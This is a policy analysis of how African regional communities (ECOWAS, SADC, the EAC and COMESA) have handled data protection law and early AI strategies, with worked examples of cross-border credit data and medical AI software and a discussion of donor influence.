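A law can also go years without a regulator to enforce it. Lesotho passed its data protection law in 2011 but still had no working commission more than a decade later. Even established regulators describe themselves as weak. In a declaration adopted in Abidjan in May 2026, members of the African network identified shortages of money, independence and technical capacity, and warned that older laws do not adequately cover the risks from AI and biometrics (APA News' *Africa adopts five year roadmap for digital sovereignty* (2026)). They also criticised the fragmentation of national laws.

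### Have binding acts worked better than model laws?

Judging only by the number of national laws, states have not followed the regional rules. SADC has only a model law, yet a higher share of its members have a data protection law than in ECOWAS. The EAC, whose framework barely deals with privacy, has about the same share as ECOWAS.

ECOWAS members have generally legislated earlier. By the end of 2017, six of its present twelve members had a data protection law, compared with five of SADC's sixteen (not counting a Seychelles statute that never took effect) and none of the EAC's eight. The Act does not explain all six, since Cabo Verde, Senegal and Benin had legislated before 2010. Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Guinea followed within about six years of its adoption, which is consistent with the Act having encouraged them. Nigeria, the largest member, did not pass a full statute until 2023.

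The evidence that regional texts drive national laws is weakest in the EAC. Kenya and Uganda passed data protection laws in 2019, Rwanda in 2021, Tanzania in 2022, and Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2023. The regional framework was already nine years old when the first of these laws passed. The GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018, is a more likely influence. It restricts transfers of personal data to countries without suitable protection, so a company in Nairobi that handles European customers' records has a commercial reason to want a recognisable privacy law at home. Domestic politics also mattered. Kenya passed its Act while its High Court was hearing a challenge to a national biometric identity scheme.

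EU influence makes it hard to tell how closely states have followed a regional text. According to DataGuidance, the ECOWAS Act partly mirrored the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. If a West African statute resembles the Act, its drafters may have copied the Act, the Directive, or a French or Portuguese law based on the Directive. South Africa's statute grew out of a national law reform project that began before SADC had a model law, so similarities between the two are weak evidence of SADC's influence.

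Donor support does not explain the difference between the communities very well either. The EU helped pay for both SADC's model law and the revision of the binding ECOWAS Act, and UNCTAD helped the EAC. Donors may have influenced the similarity of the texts more than which governments enacted them.

Legal scholars have been sceptical about the effect of the ECOWAS Act. Agelebe (2020), in *Implementation of the ECOWAS Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection*, compares it with the GDPR and argues that ECOWAS lacks the institutions to enforce it across its members, though he regards the text as a model for the continent. Lukanda finds that the 2010 Act left implementation fragmented. The evidence so far supports their scepticism. Because the Act is binding, some West African states may have passed laws sooner, but it did not give the region a common regulator or a common procedure for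 data transfers.

### An example: loan records from Lagos to Accra

Suppose a lender in Lagos wants a firm in Accra to train a credit-scoring model. The training data would include customers' repayment histories, national identification numbers and photographs for face recognition. Nigeria and Ghana both belong to ECOWAS, and each has a data protection law and a regulator.

The lender's lawyers might start with the ECOWAS Act, whose adequacy test does not apply because Ghana is an ECOWAS member. But the Act also makes national authorities responsible for authorising "transborder transfers of personal data", with no exemption for transfers within ECOWAS. The Act therefore does not forbid this transfer, but it does not guarantee that the transfer can go ahead.

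In practice the lender has to follow Nigeria's own statute, Nigeria (2023), which has a separate part on moving personal data out of the country. The lender must show that a law, a contract or another recognised instrument protects the data adequately in Ghana, or rely on an exception such as the customer's consent. The statute makes no special provision for ECOWAS destinations, so the lender would face the same test if the firm were in Singapore.

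Once the records reach Accra, Ghana's Data Protection Act of 2012 applies to the firm there. The Act requires anyone who processes data sent from abroad about foreign individuals to comply with the data protection law of the country it came from, so the firm must know Nigerian law as well as Ghanaian law. If a Ghanaian lender sent its records to Lagos, the 2012 Act would impose no general restriction on the export. The rules therefore depend on which way the data is sent, even though the same regional act binds both countries.

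This could change. APDIGH's *Data Protection Commission Amendment Bill* summarises a bill, apparently Ghanaian, under which international transfers would generally need explicit consent and might need the regulator's approval. If Ghana enacted such a rule without an exception for its neighbours, both countries would restrict data exports but require different procedures.

The legal grounds for training the model differ too. Nigerian and Ghanaian law both allow a company to process some data for its "legitimate interests", provided these do not override the rights of the people concerned. The ECOWAS Act has no such ground, so a lender without consent would have to argue that training the model was necessary for the loan contract or fell under another exception. The Act also calls for prior authorisation to process biometric data and national identification numbers, while Nigeria's statute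 relies more on conditions for sensitive data and on impact assessments. A company can therefore comply with the national law its regulator enforces without meeting the requirements of the regional act.

Another difficulty is that customers supplied their records to obtain loans, not to train a model. The 2010 ECOWAS Act forbids reuse that is incompatible with the original purpose, and the Nigerian and Ghanaian laws also restrict reuse. But the Act created no regional body to decide whether training is compatible with lending, so the two countries' regulators could reach different answers about the same dataset.

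The automated-decision rules apply once the lender uses the model to approve or reject applicants. Nigeria's statute covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects but makes exceptions, including for contracts and consent. The ECOWAS ban has no exceptions, but it covers only decisions with "legal effect", and it is debatable whether refusing a loan has one. The safest way to satisfy both would be to have an employee genuinely review each rejection.

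The revised ECOWAS Act could solve part of the problem if both regulators accept the same standard contractual clauses. The lender could then use one contract for the transfer, but it would still need a lawful ground under each country's statute for the training.

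## How far has each community got with an AI policy of its own?

The East African Community (EAC) has gone furthest. Its ministers adopted a declaration on AI in April 2026 and, according to a Ugandan newspaper, a regional strategy in October. COMESA is consulting its members about a strategy, SADC has begun work on one, and ECOWAS has proposals but no known draft. None of the four is known to have made a binding rule specifically on AI.

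| Community | AI text | Status in early December 2026 | Main outside funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | Declaration on AI | Ministers adopted it on 1 April 2026 | Germany |
| EAC | AI strategy for 2026–2031 | Experts validated it in May; a Sectoral Council reportedly adopted it in October; approval by the full Council of Ministers is unconfirmed | Germany |
| COMESA | Strategy, regulatory framework and model policies | Consultation and drafting | World Bank |
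| SADC | Strategy and regulatory framework | Work had begun by June 2026 | Unclear |
| ECOWAS | Common AI framework; pact on AI in education | Proposals | Unclear |

### The East African Community

The EAC's declaration came out of a three-day science conference in Kigali, the first in the series to deal only with AI. Two EAC institutions organised it, the Inter-University Council for East Africa and the East African Science and Technology Commission (EASTECO), with support from GIZ, the German government's development agency. The proceedings, by Sibomana, Mukanyiligira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for a Resilient, Inclusive and Innovative East Africa*, include the full text. In it the ministers responsible for science, ICT, education and EAC affairs make fifteen resolutions, among them to:

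- set up a Regional AI Technologies Fund for research and commercial products;
- establish and strengthen a centre of excellence that coordinates AI policy, research and training;
- invest in shared computing capacity and data centres;
- harmonise the rules on data governance;
- support local datasets, African language models and African ownership of data;
- promote risk-based regulation, in which stricter rules apply to uses of AI that could do more harm.

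The fund is the most concrete of these promises. It would combine public and private money, according to Kampala Post's *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty*. But the declaration does not give its size, contributors or opening date.

Uganda's science minister, Monica Musenero, had proposed in her keynote address an EAC AI Council to govern AI across the region and a framework for exchanging data across borders. The declaration does not provide for such a council. She also listed weak consumer protection among the region's four main problems, but none of the fifteen resolutions deals with it.

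The conference left the follow-up mainly to the institutions that organised it, which are to report at the next conference, in Tanzania in March 2028. The ministers in Kigali also heard about the thirty resolutions from the previous conference in 2024, which the Partner States had carried out to varying degrees. Rwanda's Usta Kaitesi warned in her closing remarks that the declaration had to be more than symbolic.

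The declaration names an "EAC AI Strategy" as one of its guiding frameworks, although experts did not validate that strategy until the following month. EASTECO led the work on it. Okitela's *EAC regional validation meeting discusses AI strategy implementation* reports that officials and experts from all eight Partner States reviewed the draft at a two-day workshop in Kampala, which EASTECO and the EAC Secretariat convened with GIZ's support. The participants were also supposed to agree on a roadmap with responsibilities, deadlines and likely costs. ITWeb Africa's *East Africa validates regional AI strategy* confirms that the EAC validated the strategy.

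The strategy is meant to bring national policies closer together, make it easier to move data across borders, and share the cost of research, infrastructure and training. EAC Germany's *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026), from the German side of the partnership, focuses mainly on jobs and skills. Its examples include a tea farmer in Kericho who gets local weather forecasts and advice on how much fertiliser to use. EASTECO's deputy head, Fortunate Muyambi, said the strategy would also offer guidelines against the misuse of AI, which suggests it would advise governments rather than set enforceable rules.

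Reports conflict on whether ministers have adopted the strategy. The EAC's Sectoral Council on Education, Science and Technology, Culture and Sports met in Kampala from 27 to 31 October. At that meeting it adopted the AI strategy, along with strategies on digital transformation and biotechnology, according to The Observer (Uganda)'s *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026). Yet on 17 November Whitehead described the strategy as a draft before ministers. That description may have been out of date, or may refer to the full Council of Ministers, which ranks above the Sectoral Councils.

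The full Council held its 48th meeting at the end of November. Akankwatsa (2026) reports in *EAC ministers move to strengthen law against cross-border trade barriers* that on 30 November the Council approved a trade bill for the regional parliament to consider. It is unclear whether the Council also dealt with the AI strategy, and nothing confirms that it adopted the strategy.

The strategy may not need a second vote. Under the EAC treaty, a Sectoral Council's decisions count as decisions of the full Council on matters the Council has assigned to it. The concept note for the May workshop also named the "relevant Sectoral Council" as the body that would formally adopt the text. If The Observer is right, ministers have therefore adopted the strategy, probably with full legal effect inside the EAC. It would still not be national law in any Partner State, and courts would have little to enforce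 because the strategy is made up of aims.

At the same October meeting, ministers made several smaller decisions that may affect people sooner. They approved an introductory AI module for university students in all subjects and told the Partner States to consider adding it to their degree programmes. They also approved a regional network of universities for AI research and teaching, ordered work on AI certification benchmarks for Kiswahili, and endorsed three texts on AI in teacher education, including one on codes of conduct.

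The EAC's record suggests that many but not all of these decisions will be carried out. Of the 3,697 decisions and directives from the Council's first 47 meetings, governments and EAC bodies have fully implemented 2,587, or 70 per cent, and have not implemented 272 at all, with the other 838 somewhere in between, according to Channel Africa's *EAC officials meet in Uganda to boost regional trade*. The count gives a decision to hold a meeting the same weight as a decision to change a law, so it is a poor guide to how often the difficult ones are carried out.

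### COMESA

COMESA is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 it opened a four-day consultation in Nairobi with officials, regulators, companies and development partners. Zambia Monitor's *COMESA seeks regional AI framework* reports that Leonard Chitundu, COMESA's telecommunications officer, told participants this was the start of the process. Whitehead reported in July that the consultations would extend to all 21 member states, beginning with Kenya and Zambia. ITWeb Africa's *COMESA maps regional AI strategy* describes another four-day consultation that COMESA held in Kigali.

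The money comes from the World Bank's Inclusive Digitalisation in Eastern and Southern Africa (IDEA) programme. allAfrica puts the programme at $2.5 billion over eight years, with a $10 million grant for COMESA in the first phase. AI policy is a small part of IDEA, which mainly aims to bring internet access to 180 million people and digital services to 100 million.

Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya pushes for common AI rules across COMESA* reports that COMESA plans to produce a regional AI strategy, a harmonised regulatory framework and an action plan on digital inclusion. COMESA's *Harnessing AI for Inclusive Digital Transformation* also promises "model policy frameworks", which governments could adapt or ignore. The legal form of the regulatory framework matters more, because COMESA's Council of Ministers could issue it as a binding regulation, as it did with its competition rules in 2025, or publish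 it as guidance. Any one of the 21 member governments could block a binding version.

COMESA was still developing its AI frameworks in early December, according to Waitathu's *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework*, which gives their purpose as the "safe, responsible, and inclusive" development and use of AI. No date is known for their validation or for a decision by ministers.

### SADC, ECOWAS and the other four

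SADC had begun work on an AI strategy and a regulatory framework by June 2026, but it is unclear who is drafting them and how far they have got. In September 2022, almost two years before the Continental AI Strategy, Namibia and UNESCO held a forum on AI for southern Africa. Its participants adopted the Windhoek Statement, a set of recommendations on AI policy, ethics and skills. The statement did not bind SADC's members because neither SADC's Summit nor its Council had adopted it.

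SADC's regulatory framework will probably be a model law or guidelines, since a protocol on AI could wait years for enough ratifications.

ECOWAS has the second-strongest legal tools of the four communities, after the EAC, but has made the least progress on AI policy. Participants at a dialogue in Lagos in January 2026 called for a common AI framework for West Africa, and lawmakers have proposed a regional pact on AI in education. Neither proposal has legal force, and a pact would bind governments only if the Council of Ministers or the heads of state turned it into a community act.

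ECOWAS has related texts to build on, including a 2021 cybersecurity strategy and a data protection Act, which its heads of state revised in July 2026. That revision took twenty months to go from validation by experts to adoption by heads of state. If an AI act took as long, a draft validated in January 2027 would be adopted in September 2028, just over two years before the Continental AI Strategy ends.

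It is not known whether ECCAS, IGAD, the AMU or CEN-SAD has started an AI policy of its own. An ECCAS official sat on the task force for the Continental AI Strategy, but no regional AI text from ECCAS was found. IGAD took part in a workshop on digital connectivity with the EAC and the World Bank in September 2026 (East African Community, 2026). The workshop was not about AI policy, though better connectivity would help any later work on AI. Nothing was found for the AMU or CEN-SAD. The AMU's heads of state have not held a summit since 1994, so an AMU policy on AI is unlikely.

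### What the regional texts take from the Continental AI Strategy

The EAC's declaration thanks the AU Commission for its support but names only EAC documents as guiding frameworks and does not cite the Continental AI Strategy. Elsewhere in the conference proceedings, Sibomana and colleagues describe the continental strategy as a call on the RECs to promote AI in public services, build research capacity and cooperate. The EAC's own strategy has a clearer link, since the concept note for its validation workshop lists the Continental AI Strategy among the frameworks the EAC strategy should align with. COMESA and SADC have no known drafts, and the Windhoek Statement predates the Continental AI Strategy.

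The African Union grouped the actions in its Strategy under five aims: to maximise the benefits of AI, build capabilities, minimise risks, stimulate investment and foster cooperation. The EAC's ministers addressed all five in Kigali, but most of their fifteen resolutions concern skills, research, infrastructure, data and finance. Only one is mainly about risk. It calls for risk-based regulation, transparency, accountability and alignment with international standards, but does not specify which uses of AI are risky or who would check them.

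The largest gap is in safety and oversight. The Continental AI Strategy proposes an ethics board, oversight councils and an expert group on peace and security, but the Kigali declaration has no equivalent of any of them. The planned centre of excellence would both coordinate policy and promote research and innovation, which would leave it poorly placed to refuse approval to an AI system. The declaration also does not provide for testing AI systems before governments use them or for reporting accidents afterwards.

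The declaration omits testing procedures partly because the ministers were meeting at a science and innovation conference and the document is only two pages long. The EAC strategy should contain them. Its conveners want it to address bias, loss of privacy, job losses and digital inequality, while COMESA lists ethics, data privacy, security and inequality for its own work. Both lists suit the AI that banks, employers and ministries already use, but neither mentions failures of the most capable AI systems or the loss of human control over them. Governments in the region would have to look outside the EAC and COMESA for guidance on those subjects.

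### Kenya between two communities

Kenya, a member of both the EAC and COMESA, had an AI policy before either community. In March 2025 it launched a national strategy for 2025–2030, aiming to become Africa's leading AI hub, according to the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026) by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The strategy's three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. According to EY (2025), the government acknowledges in the strategy that Kenya has no dedicated AI law and relies on data protection law, sectoral policies and proposed rules.

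Suppose a company in Nairobi has built software that reads chest X-rays and wants to sell it to hospitals in Uganda and Zambia. Uganda belongs to both the EAC and COMESA, and Zambia belongs to COMESA but not the EAC. Suppose also that the EAC's text recommends a trial in local hospitals before such software goes on sale, while COMESA's recommends only that the seller register the product and disclose its error rate.

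If both texts are guidance, Kenya can follow either without breaking a regional rule. It could require the trial, the registration and the disclosure together, which would satisfy everyone at some cost to the company. It could also adopt only the lighter COMESA version, but Uganda might then insist on a local trial. The company would again have to meet separate national rules, the problem both communities set out to solve.

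Binding texts from the EAC and COMESA would conflict only if Kenya could not obey both. Such a conflict is most likely over data storage. Kampala Post reports that the EAC's members want AI systems trained on East African data and want that data stored in the region. A conflict would arise, for example, if the regional parliament passed an Act requiring X-ray images to stay on servers inside the EAC, and COMESA's Council made a regulation guaranteeing that companies could store data in any of its 21 member states. A company in Kenya that stored X-ray images in a cheaper data centre in Egypt would then be within its COMESA rights but in breach of the EAC Act. The Kenyan government would have to break one commitment or negotiate an exemption.

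Such a clash is some way off, and the more practical difficulty for now is coordination inside the Kenyan government. The EAC strategy went through ministers responsible for education and science. The ICT director of Kenya's State Department for Trade was at the press briefing for COMESA's Nairobi meeting (The Star (Kenya), 2026). The national strategy came from the ministry for the digital economy. Officials in these three parts of government could each agree to something reasonable without knowing what the other two had accepted.

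The Kigali declaration supports national AI policies "aligned with" the EAC strategy, but Kenya and Rwanda had already adopted theirs. Uganda and Tanzania were still drafting in mid-2026, according to CIPIT, so they can take the EAC strategy into account as they write. To align with it, Kenya would have to revise a strategy that runs until 2030 or wait for the next one.

The EAC and COMESA could avoid much of this by agreeing on common definitions and a common list of high-risk uses before COMESA finishes its draft. They could do so through the channel they already share with SADC, which the three communities have been using to prepare a joint simplified trade regime that they aimed to validate in early 2026 (SADC, 2025). A similar arrangement for AI would help the Democratic Republic of Congo most, because it belongs to all three. There is no sign yet that the secretariats have proposed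 one.

### Do donors set the agenda?

Foreign donors have paid for much of this work. Critics argue that donors who fund policy decide what gets written, and there is some support for that view here. GIZ supported the Kigali conference and the workshop that validated the EAC strategy, and it supports the EAC AI Alliance, the platform that is supposed to guide the strategy's implementation. EAC Germany presents the EU's AI Act as a benchmark for the region. At the Kigali conference, the British High Commission and an African telecommunications institute ran a session on Africa's voice in global AI governance, which aimed to form a working group. COMESA's AI policy work is one component of a World Bank programme on digital access, and this may favour the parts of AI policy that fit the programme.

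The usual defence of donor funding is that the communities cannot do this work alone, and the EAC's staffing supports it. The EAC had a freeze on recruitment in its institutions until August 2026, when the Council of Ministers lifted it and approved hiring in phases, according to New Vision's *EAC ministers approve phased recruitment to strengthen community institutions* (2026). EASTECO was therefore preparing an AI strategy for eight countries while the EAC's hiring was restricted. Without German money, the strategy would probably have been delayed or never prepared. Donor rules can also improve the process. The World Bank requires the projects it finances to have a plan for consulting the people they affect, and COMESA's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025) is the one for IDEA.

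The content of the Kigali declaration is also evidence that donors did not dictate it. It favours African ownership of data, local cloud infrastructure and procurement of home-grown products. African governments have their own reasons to pursue these aims, and some of them would take business from foreign suppliers. Experts from all eight Partner States reviewed the strategy before it went to ministers. Showing that a donor had changed a particular clause would require the successive drafts and the instructions to the consultants, which neither community is known to have published.

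Donors may have more influence over what happens next, as they did with the university network. The organisers in Kigali invited universities to apply as national "nodes", which EAC Germany presents as part of the German-backed Alliance, and ministers approved the network seven months later. The same declaration includes an AI fund and risk-based regulation, but neither has made as much visible progress. The network may have been easier to set up, since universities like to cooperate and ministers rarely object to training. But if the EAC's Partner States put none of their own money into the strategy, the parts that donors want to fund will go ahead first, and regulation is expensive, slow and unlikely to attract private investors. A small budget line from the Partner States for drafting and supervising AI rules would give them more control than another declaration about sovereignty.
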